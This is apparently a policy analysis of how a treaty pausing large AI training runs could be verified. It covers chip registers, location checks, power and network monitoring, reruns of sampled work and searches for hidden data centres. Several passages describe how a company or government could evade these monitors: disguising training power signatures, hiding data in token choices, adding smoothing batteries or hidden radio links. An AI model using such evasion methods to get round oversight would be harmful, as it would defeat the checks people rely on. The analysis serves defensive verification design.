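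Even the count of traced chips rests partly on inference. Epoch AI estimates the holdings of the largest American companies from Nvidia's statements about its biggest customers, analysts' estimates and the companies' spending. These figures are good enough for studying the industry, but an inspector would want invoices and serial numbers. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so an inspector could cover most of it by checking five companies' accounts. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Wasil and colleagues, suggests analysing customs data to track chips that cross borders.

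Each member would have to submit a register of its clusters within 120 days of the treaty taking effect and update it every 90 days. The register would list the location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips. Owners would give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and inspectors could watch the move.

The draft's first deadline conflicts with its own appendix. The main text gives members 120 days to find every cluster above sixteen H100-equivalents and move it into a registered facility. Under the appendix's timeline, authorities would find clusters of more than 10,000 on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100, but would need two years to find the rest. An honest government could therefore be in breach on day 121 because it was still searching, and a dishonest one could use the same excuse.

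Inspectors wouldn't have to count every chip on a visit. Suppose that 1% of the serial numbers on a site's register belong to chips that are no longer there. If inspectors look for 300 of the listed chips at random, the chance that at least one is missing is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This is an efficient way to catch chips that have left a registered site. It can't catch chips that nobody registered.

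Scrapped chips need records too. Under the treaty, a broken or surplus chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, and governments could buy broken chips to make sure that nobody repaired them. If the world had 20 million chips and each lasted five years, owners would retire 4 million a year. If they secretly kept 1% of those, they would have 40,000 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 hours.

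### Smuggled chips and location checks

Smuggling makes sales records inaccurate. Even when a sale looks fully traced, the invoice may name a buyer in one country while the chip is running in another. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They don't explain how they reached that estimate, and its upper end is nearly as large as the 1.1 million that the ownership data lists for all of China. Either the upper end is too high or the ownership data misses many of the smuggled chips.

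The size of China's total stock is also uncertain. In the ownership data, China has 5% to 6% of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a newer estimate, based on customs records, that China has about 10% of the computing power added since 2022, including chips made in China. The two estimates cover different periods, which may explain part of the gap. Still, American inspectors who received a Chinese register would struggle to tell whether it was complete or left out almost half the chips.

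A location check could expose a false address without a visit. In the usual proposal, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after ten milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal travels both ways. An owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. The check might show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Beijing, but it would not identify the building. It also fails if someone copies the chip's secret signing key to another device.

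Location checks are still at an early stage. In December 2025 Nvidia said it was preparing optional software to help data-centre operators keep track of their chips. Owners who want to prove compliance can use it, but smugglers can leave it out. Scher and colleagues raise the same objection to adding location tracking through updates, and doubt that current chips could resist tampering by a capable government. They cite an estimate that developing secure on-chip controls would take two to five years. Until then, they would rely on on-site inspectors.

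The Chip Security Act, which US Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a means of verifying their location before companies could export them. Exporters would have to tell the government if they learned that a chip had been diverted. A treaty would need checks that both governments trusted, but the bill is about exports and would not give China any way to check chips inside the United States.

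The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that such methods detect violations but do not enforce the rules. Somebody has to investigate when a chip stops responding. A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses its computing power without adopting something like the identity checks that banks make on their customers.

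### If one per cent of the chips are missing

Suppose the world has 10 million H100-equivalents and inspectors have accounted for 99% of them. The missing 1% is still 100,000 chips, which together could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours.

The real total is higher. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. One per cent of 20 million is 200,000 chips, which could do the run in three and a half hours. Epoch AI also found that computing capacity had recently grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that growth continued through 2026, the total would reach about 52 million by the end of the year, and the missing 1% could do the run in about 80 minutes.

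| World total (H100-equivalents) | Missing 1% | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million (assumed) | 100,000 | 7 hours |
| 20 million (end of 2025) | 200,000 | 3½ hours |
| 52 million (extrapolated to end of 2026) | 520,000 | 80 minutes |

These times describe the worst case, in which one cheat holds every missing chip in a single working cluster. Most gaps in a real inventory would come from typing errors, broken chips and boxes in transit, spread over thousands of owners. But a cheat would need only a very small part of the gap, because about 80 H100s can complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in a year. To rule out such a run by accounting alone, inspectors could lose track of no more than 80 chips in 20 million, or four in every million.

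No estimate of the world total is nearly that precise, and two honest inspectors could disagree by far more than 1% even if no one hid any chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* gives its most certain estimates for Nvidia and its least certain for Amazon's own chips, for which it relies on indirect evidence. The units also differ, because Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed, while the treaty's definition starts from 16-bit speed. A chip that is equally fast in both formats counts for half as much under Epoch AI's method as under the treaty's, because an H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

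Chip accounting therefore can't show that nobody is training in secret, but it can narrow the search. If the records show that 3,000 chips went to a distributor that has since closed, investigators know how large a cluster to look for and whom to ask first.

### Eight proposals and a breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four deal with verification methods and so give no compute threshold. These are *Verification for International AI Governance*, from an Oxford group, and the proposals by Baker and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Wasil and colleagues. The other four are MIRI's treaty, the pause button proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column below is calculated for H100s at 40% use.

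| Proposal | Bans runs above | Requires monitoring or a licence above | Registers or licenses clusters above | H100s needed to reach the ban in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s | 325 |
| The pause button | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure | 3,250 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 100 H100s | 325,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 1,000 H100s | 325,000 |

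The strictest ban has a threshold a thousand times lower than the loosest. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* set the same limit on total FLOP, but *A Narrow Path* limits a cluster's speed to that of about 10,000 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* to that of about 100,000. The largest allowed cluster would need eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP under the first proposal and about nine and a half months under the second. The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* would therefore prevent a forbidden run in practice, even if nobody counted the FLOP.

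Koopmanschap and Barten argue that every enforcement system has a breaking point, a facility size below which it stops working. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other two tasks, policing registered chips and making sure new chips are registered, so the search sets the breaking point. Outsiders can find most facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, but smaller ones are much harder to find. Nobody can fully rule out a deliberately hidden facility, even one with 100,000 H100-equivalents.

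Ten thousand H100s working for 90 days at 40% use perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By that standard, the two bans at 10²⁷ FLOP are comfortably enforceable against an owner who doesn't try to hide. The pause button and MIRI's treaty are not enforceable, because a forbidden run would fit in a facility too small to find reliably. The problem is worse for the pause button, since Koopmanschap and Barten list no measure in it for finding hidden chips, whereas MIRI's treaty includes satellites, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

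A hidden facility of 100,000 H100s would perform only about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, but in a year it would pass 10²⁷ and violate even the loosest ban. The risk therefore depends on how long a facility runs as well as how many chips it has. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP could take 10,000 chips for a month or 1,000 chips for ten months. The longer run is harder to see from above because it uses fewer chips, but it gives employees more time to talk.

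The figure of 10,000 chips is also uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten say it rests on one piece of open research, a program that identified data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed four smaller ones. The largest of those four used 3.2 megawatts, so the program's actual detection limit could be nearer 4,000 chips. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect even smaller facilities.

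Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about finding small clusters. They are unsure whether authorities could find clusters of 1,000 chips, and expect serious difficulty only below about 100. Much of the disagreement comes from who is searching. A national government can demand sales records, question technicians and send in the police, and MIRI relies on these powers to find small clusters. If the government itself is cheating, these powers don't help other countries, which have only satellites, intelligence and whatever access they can negotiate. Koopmanschap and Barten do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP might well stop companies in both countries but not either government.

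Koopmanschap and Barten note that if inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins, because the hidden stock can't grow after that. It shrinks as chips wear out, although better training methods would let a cheat do more with those that remain. The first search gets harder with every quarter that new chips go untracked. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom alone shipped chips made for Google with the computing power of 2 million H100s. MIRI wants governments to begin tracking chips now, which they could do without a treaty.

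## Checking what a declared data centre computes

Inspectors who count chips can learn where the chips are but not what they compute. Suppose a company has registered a data centre with 12,800 H100s and says that it runs only inference, answering customers' questions with finished models. If the company switched all the chips to training at 40% of their top speed, it could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 55 hours. The inspectors want to know whether this has happened, but the company doesn't want to show them its models.

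### How training and inference differ

Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so inspectors can't learn much from the arithmetic alone. The two differ more in how the chips work together.

In a large training run, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different text. After every step they exchange gradients, the corrections each group has calculated for every parameter, so that all the copies change in the same way. Groups of chips running inference exchange no gradients. They receive questions and send answers, which is far less data.

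Training also needs more memory than inference for a model of the same size, often about 16 bytes per parameter compared with one or two, because the chips have to store gradients and other values used to update the model. But during inference, companies fill the spare memory with data about the conversations in progress, so full memory isn't good evidence of training.

Power use is a better sign of whether a data centre is training a model or answering customers' questions. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then slow down while they exchange gradients, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Ordinary inference has no such steady rhythm, because customers' questions arrive at irregular times and need answers of different lengths.

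### Why reinforcement learning blurs the difference

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks by running inference, and only the updates that follow change the model. The developer has to keep generating new attempts because each update changes the model (Gholipour and Assuncao, 2026, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*). *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generating these attempts can take 70% of the computing when answers run to 16,000 tokens.

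The two stages can run on different chips. *ReFlow* (2026) describes systems that generate attempts on one set of chips while another set updates the model. The data centre in the example could therefore generate all the attempts for a training run whose updates happened elsewhere, and a monitor that classified its work as inference would be correct.

A pause agreement has to specify whether such work counts as training. If it does, inspectors could check for the repeated arrival of new versions of the model. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and *SortedRL* gives 15 to 20 minutes as the typical time for one round of attempts with a model of that size. A customer service has no obvious reason to replace its model several times an hour. This evidence would be weaker if the developer changed only a small part of the model each time. *Hardware-Level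 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules.

### Inspectors, cameras and slow links

Inspectors could start by visiting the data centre to count the chips, trace the cables and install cameras. The cameras would show if anyone later moved a chip or plugged in a new cable, but not what the chips are computing. Inspectors could find that out by reading the code as it runs, but they might then learn how the company builds its models.

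Scher and Thiergart suggest a method that needs no access to code. The company would divide its chips into pods of 128, which makes 100 pods in this data centre. Chips within a pod would have fast links to one another, but each pod would have only a very slow link to everything outside it. Inspectors would check the equipment, and cameras would monitor it. A physical switch could allow a fast connection about every 48 hours to load a new model.

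Scher and Thiergart work out the traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. In ordinary training, each pod sends and receives a full set of gradients every 6.2 seconds, at two bytes per gradient. For inference, a pod reads about 40,000 tokens a second, at 17 bits per token:

Training: 405 billion × 2 bytes / 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second

Inference: 40,000 × 17 bits ≈ 85 kilobytes per second

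Training needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic as inference, but developers could narrow that gap by using training methods that send less data. Scher and Thiergart allow for methods that send 100 times less data 100 times less often, which would bring training down to about 13 megabytes per second. Slowing even that training a hundredfold would require a limit of about 131 kilobytes per second, only one and a half times what inference needs. Compressing the text would widen that margin, since they think a token could take up less than one bit.

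The main weakness is that a pod can train a model by itself. A pod of 128 H100s running at 40% of top speed would take seven and a half months to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 23 days to reach the 10²³ FLOP limit that MIRI's draft treaty sets for further training of existing models. Smaller pods would take longer but would also make inference less efficient. The bandwidth limit could rule out legitimate services that handle images or video. A hidden radio link as fast as a 5G phone connection could get around it, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

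Slow links would hinder reinforcement learning too. The model's attempts at tasks are text, so a pod could still send them out, but if it could load a new model only every two days, most attempts would come from an outdated version.

### Measuring the power supply

In 2026, researchers tested several ways of recognising AI training from electrical measurements. The cheapest uses readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected these readings from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and trained a classifier that was right 98.2% of the time. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest attempts to disguise training, which the researchers had designed using knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier and left out of its training data. A more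 basic problem is that the company controls the software that reports the readings, so it could send false ones unless the chips were protected against tampering.

An inspector's own sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. They separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was the update to the model's parameters, which never happens during inference. The most effective of four ways to disguise training cut detection to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, but adding a check for the update raised it to at least 98%. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

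One meter could cover the whole building, which would be much less work than putting a probe on all 12,800 chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter at a site declared to run inference and wrote a program to track the rhythm of training as it drifted. The program detected at least 96% of undisguised training from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

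A 1% false-alarm rate every five minutes means about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a method that combines a whole day's readings and gives a false alarm about once in a thousand days. It detected 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise they found. In small experiments, that disguise needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model. But inspectors watching a thousand sites would still get a false alarm most days. Some would come from large batches of inference, which can also have a regular rhythm. Batteries that smooth the power supply could hide the rhythm, and a company might install them for good reasons. The inspectors would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

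In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected many such methods to be easy to evade, perhaps by training 20% more slowly. The newer results suggest that disguising training would slow it by more than that. But these results come from single chips, small groups of chips and a simulation, and a government that badly wanted a model might accept training that took twice as long.

Scher and Thiergart thought inspectors could do better by reading the code once while recording the chip's electrical signature, then checking only that the signature stayed the same. Kimpson (2026) tried this on one H200 chip in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The monitor was trained only on examples of permitted work. It caught all 188 episodes of model training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 12,800 chips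 monitored separately would produce about 1,450 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once.

The method depends on a good baseline recording. When the recording left out some permitted work, Kimpson's monitor raised alarms almost constantly whenever that work ran, so inspectors would notice the omission. But if the company secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could learn to classify training as normal and raise no alarms. Inspectors could test it with known training, but Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every such failure. They would therefore need to be sure what the chips were running during the recording.

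### Monitoring the network

A company that trains a forbidden model in a declared data centre will probably want to get the model out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device meant to make that difficult. It would sit on every data cable between the chips and the outside world and calculate a fingerprint of everything that passed through. Inspectors would receive only the fingerprints, and the company would keep the data. Inspectors would later choose some of the fingerprints, and the company would have to hand over the matching data to a secure facility, which would check whether the declared work had produced it. The company couldn't substitute other data, because it wouldn't match the fingerprint.

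Each side would worry that the other had tampered with the device. Cankaya and colleagues use optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre, so that both sides can monitor the traffic without trusting the same processor. The device would also overwrite unused parts of each message and send messages at fixed intervals, because the company could otherwise hide information in the unused parts or in the timing.

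The company could still hide information in the answers. A model often has several reasonable choices for the next token (a word or part of one), and the company could use those choices as a code. Even if inspectors reran the work, small differences in the arithmetic between runs would let the company hide about 0.1 bits per token. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens a second, the 12,800 chips could leak about 2.6 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in 36 days. Reproducing the arithmetic exactly would prevent most of this leakage.

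The device is only a design so far, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The device would not stop the company from training a model and using it inside the building. Baker and colleagues also propose monitors on the links between chips, which could detect chips exchanging gradients. But researchers still need to work out how to use that traffic to confirm that the chips ran only the declared work.

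### Security features in the chips

Some AI chips can already produce signed evidence of the software they are running, as *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. As the software loads, the hardware takes a fingerprint of each part and signs the list of fingerprints. An inspector sends the chip a new random number to include in its reply, so that the company can't reuse an old reply. The inspector then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those of approved inference software.

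This shows the inspector which program loaded without showing what customers asked or what the model's parameters are. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that it slows a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7% and a larger one by almost nothing. But the paper adds that designers have achieved this speed partly by giving up protection against physical attacks. That is a serious weakness here because the company has the chips in its own building and could forge the evidence if it extracted a chip's secret number.

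The inspecting government would also have to trust the manufacturer. China might not believe a certificate from Nvidia, and the United States might not believe one from Huawei. Even ordinary customers can't yet use the feature widely. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that the underlying technology existed, but that the services it examined from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon did not offer it to people calling their models.

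Scher and Thiergart suggest putting a separate secure processor next to each existing chip, inside a box that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the company's records. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years, whereas building the same protection into new AI chips might take three to five years.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

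The inspectors could also check the company's records by repeating some of the computation. Shavit (2023) proposed the original scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it produced each snapshot, and inspectors would track chips so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

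Later researchers extended the idea to other work, including inference. In this data centre it could go as follows:

1. The company divides its work into segments, each covering one pod for one day, and records the model, software, inputs and outputs.
2. It gives the inspectors a fingerprint of every record before it knows which ones they will check.
3. The inspectors choose segments at random, and the company supplies the data.
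4. A computer that both sides trust repeats the work and compares the results.

A 30-day month has 3,000 segments. Suppose that 300 of them were really illicit training, which the company recorded as inference, and that each segment has a 1% chance of being checked. The chance that the inspectors pick at least one of the 300 is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Those 300 segments would be enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. A run of 10²³ FLOP would take only 23 segments, and the chance of catching it would fall to 21%. Inspectors can raise that chance without more computing by asking for shorter segments. If each covered an hour instead of a day, the same run would take about 550 segments, and checking 1% of all segments would catch it 99.6% of the time.

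Rerunning a computation to check it only works if an honest rerun gives the same result. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. If inspectors accept small differences, a cheat can hide things in them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that common inference software gives bit-for-bit identical results if the company records the type of chip, the exact model, the software, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they handled together. A few programs add numbers in an unpredictable order, so their results can't be repeated this way.

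Inspectors may not need AI chips to check a company's answers. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that exactly reproduced the results of four types of Nvidia chip running parts of a small language model. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, did the same for the matrix multiplications that make up most AI computing. Cankaya calculates that checking 3,200 answers would give a 96% chance of catching a company that had falsified one in a thousand, however many answers it produced. About 30 ordinary processors could check that many answers of average length every day, assuming that imitating the chips makes the work ten times slower.

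Training is harder to rerun exactly than inference because training software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients instead and allows for the differences that honest reruns produce. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reruns selected parts of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, using records that the developer sealed beforehand. These problems with rerunning training don't arise at a site that really runs only inference.

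### Work missing from the records

The 95% figure depends on the records listing all the work, even if some of it is described falsely. If the company left out the 300 illicit segments, the inspectors could rerun everything on the list and find nothing wrong. They therefore have to check that the listed work accounts for nearly all of the 9.2 million chip-hours in the month. The company might hide time spent on training by falsely claiming that some chips were idle or that its inference ran more slowly than it did.

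Every calculation uses energy, but total energy use is only a rough check on computation because the energy per calculation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the company controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured these effects on Nvidia A100s in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. In the worst case, energy readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a faster format. The 116% figure was a cautious upper limit, but a schedule they constructed could still hide 41%.

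Rerunning the declared work under the same conditions shows how much energy it should have used. With this and other restrictions on how the company runs its chips, Kimpson and colleagues reduced the maximum hidden share to 5.9%. If the same percentage applied to the 12,800 H100s, the hidden share could still complete 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two weeks. An energy check that strict would help enforce a ban set as high as 10²⁷ FLOP, but it couldn't enforce MIRI's limit without other methods.

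### Checking work without seeing it

Whoever reruns the work needs the company's model and its customers' conversations. Scher and Thiergart think governments might one day guard this information as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons.

One answer is a small computing facility that both sides guard. The company would load its data, the facility would rerun the sample, and the inspectors would learn only whether it matched. Both sides would have to trust the building and its machines, because the company would want nothing else to leave and the inspectors would need to know that a reported match was genuine. A monitor like the one Cankaya and colleagues designed could help reassure the company.

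*Double Blind Evals* uses the chips' own security features to keep an auditor's tests secret from the developer and the developer's model secret from the auditor. Each side checks the signed list of software before releasing any data. This method needs less guarding but relies on the chips resisting attack, so for rival governments it would probably work best inside a building they both control.

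A third approach, a mathematical method called a zero-knowledge proof, lets the company prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the inputs. Cankaya reports that these proofs have become significantly faster but notes that the calculation must be exactly repeatable. Even a perfect proof would cover only the work the company declared.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues organise these methods into six layers. They argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that using several would protect against one failing.

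| Layer | What it would do | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record each chip's work in a form outsiders can trust | Shows the most about how the chips are used | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and some chips may need replacing |
| Network monitors | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
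| Physical sensors and reruns | Check that declared work is real and accounts for the site's total computing | Can be added to existing chips | Needs a trusted computing facility |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Ready fairly soon | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
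| National intelligence | Gather evidence without the other side's help | A government can do it alone | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Some of the layers that Baker and colleagues call "largely independent" would share equipment in practice. The network monitors and the sensors may depend on the same trusted facility to analyse their data, so an attacker who compromised that facility could defeat both layers at once.

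Baker and colleagues also designed the layers for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. This data centre could reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 55 hours, so enforcing that limit would mean using the layers to check much shorter work than they were designed for.

### What inspectors could use now

Inspections and cameras need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think slow links would need only minor changes to existing equipment and might be one of the most effective methods if governments needed verification soon. Interviews could also begin quickly. Power meters are easy to install, but researchers still have to test the detection methods that rely on them in a real data centre, so at first an alarm should lead only to questions. A company could start keeping the records needed for exact reruns of inference today, while governments built a facility to check them.

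The more ambitious methods will take longer. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they studied needed years of research. Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that a state could probably get around the chip features, network monitors and sensors until researchers had made substantial progress. The 2026 experiments made some of that progress, especially on exact reruns and power measurements, but they haven't yet produced a system that anyone has tested against a determined government.

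Physical access can replace some of the missing technology. If the chips' location can't be verified remotely, inspectors can count the chips on site and leave cameras behind. If there is no reliable classifier, inspectors can read the code on site. If the secure facility isn't ready, they can watch the company rerun a sample on its own machines, though they would then have to check those machines for tampering. These substitutes all let inspectors see more, so the governments that trust each other least would find them hardest to accept.

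If the two sides can't agree on any of this in time, the company can turn the chips off. Scher and Thiergart mention this as an option for emergencies or while a monitoring system is being set up. A simple power meter could confirm that the chips are off without revealing anything about the models, but the company's customers would lose their service.

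## Secret data centres and training spread over many sites

Power meters, cameras and reruns help only at sites the inspectors know about. Someone could secretly break a pause by training in one hidden data centre, or by dividing the training among many sites small enough to escape notice.

A large site is hard to hide mainly because it uses so much electricity. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) estimates that an H100 and its share of the server use about 1 kilowatt in practice, and that cooling adds 30% to 110%. With fairly efficient cooling, 100,000 H100s would need about 140 megawatts, as much as 115,000 American homes use. Sixteen H100s in an ordinary building would need about 26 kilowatts, as much as twenty homes use.

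### What a large site gives away

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can learn from satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of land clearing to October 2023. Coloured smears on the first building's cooling fans in a satellite photograph show that it was running by June 2025. Some satellites record each colour a moment apart, so only a turning fan leaves a smear. In March 2026 water vapour hung over the first building but not over the second, which still had a crane above it. By May the second building's fans were turning too, and cars were parked outside.

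Epoch AI has to estimate the rest. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* describes how its staff count the cooling units and fans, use a model to estimate power from them, and then convert the power into computing capacity. For Horinger in August 2026, they estimated 170 megawatts for the computing equipment and a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents. Because no photograph shows the chips, Epoch AI infers their type partly from which chips Huawei had available. It also assumes that 76% of the rack space is in use, a figure reported for the wider district. If every rack were full, the same buildings would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

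Analysts rely partly on published documents even to work out what the buildings are for. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) conclude that much of the campus is specialised for AI, based on Huawei documents that describe servers designed for large models. Land clearing at Horinger followed an official ceremony, and the local government later announced when one building was complete. A secret project would publish none of this, so analysts might find the building and its cooling equipment without being able to tell what was inside.

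Open-source coverage is also uneven. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, but Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of them are in China, because more can't be verified from open sources. The absence of a Chinese site from the list is therefore very weak evidence that the site doesn't exist.

Satellite images can still expose a false statement about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company announcements with images of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis, and finds inconsistencies at both.

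Satellites are good at finding data centres larger than about 10 megawatts but poor at finding smaller ones, because of the cooling equipment each needs. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a 10-megawatt data centre could fit into 2,000 square metres but would need a row of large cooling towers. That would look odd for a building that small, since only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have even one cooling tower. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel.

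Monitors who can't observe a site's cooling can check its power supply, but they usually need the local utility's help, and they also have to consider off-grid generators. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a government might be able to power even a very large site without the grid, though it would still have to get rid of the heat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal a site on the seabed.

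Purchases can provide evidence of a secret data centre without overhead imagery. Baker and colleagues suggest checking suppliers' records, since data centres need many specialised parts besides chips. They also suggest comparing buildings with their plans, as nuclear inspectors do. This could reveal a hidden room inside a declared data centre, where the heat and traffic from a second set of chips would otherwise be hard to distinguish from the site's normal activity. Construction workers and staff may also reveal what they know.

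### A model of the search for small sites

Parshall's model estimates how many inspections it would take to find small hidden sites in the United States. It covers a private company or group hiding sites from the government, not a government hiding them from its rivals. It assumes that the hidden sites draw their power from the electricity grid and that officials can trust readings from the grid.

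A site with its own electricity meter would be fairly easy to spot. Of 5.9 million American commercial buildings, about 943,000 use more than 25 kilowatts on average. Most of these use much less at night, whereas chips in training run around the clock. Parshall measured 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts and found six whose use was similarly steady. In a model of the national building stock, only about eight of the 492,000 buildings above 50 kilowatts had such steady use. If the measured sample were typical, there would be about 3,700, but inspectors could visit even that many. Neither figure covers buildings between 25 and 50 kilowatts, a range that would include a sixteen-chip site with its own meter.

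Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, at up to 4,000 sites that each used roughly as much power as sixteen H100s. The utility compared the power entering each part of the network with the power its meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80%. This method works less well against someone who pays for their electricity, because the two figures then match. Searching customers' records also raises privacy problems. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued.

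The harder case is a small site that shares a meter with a larger business. Parshall assumes that somebody would notice unless the business used at least five times as much power as the hidden site. About 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide sixteen H100s in this way. If inspectors visit a random share f of them, and k contain hidden chips, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

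Parshall assumes that inspectors have two years to find a training run spread over many sites. Under a strict pause, a longer run would make little sense, because a run that started later with better methods would overtake it. In two years, 131 sites with sixteen H100s each could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors would need to visit about 2.3% of the 235,000 sites to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. That is about 2,600 visits a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 that the American workplace safety agency already makes.

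The table shows how the answer changes with the size of the run and two of the assumptions. The fourth column is calculated from the formula, and the last is Parshall's worst case, which allows for small sites hidden inside much larger businesses.

| Forbidden run | Hidden sites | Visits a year for a 95% chance | If inspectors recognise only half the sites they visit | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
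| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,000 | 48,000 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,600 | 5,300 | 6,700 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 530 | 800 |

Larger breaches are easier to find because they need more sites. With 30,000 visits a year, inspectors would have an even chance of finding one of the 131 sites within about two weeks. With only 13 sites, they would need about five months for an even chance and 19 months for a 95% chance.

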